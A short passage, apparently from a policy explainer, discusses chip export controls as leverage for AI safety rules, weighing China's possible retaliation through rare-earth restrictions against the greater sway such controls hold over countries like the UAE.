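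China could also retaliate. In 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, it restricted exports of rare-earth metals, which many Western manufacturers need. A demand that China could meet might provoke less retaliation than controls meant to keep it behind, but neither government has tried such a demand.

A threat to cut off chips is more likely to work on countries that are not trying to win the AI race. The United Arab Emirates wants to host data centres but has no advanced chip industry, so it would lose a great deal if its supply stopped and gain little by refusing basic safety rules. A chip agreement could therefore keep developers from relocating to such countries even if China stayed out. The main remaining risk would be that Chinese developers displace regulated ones.
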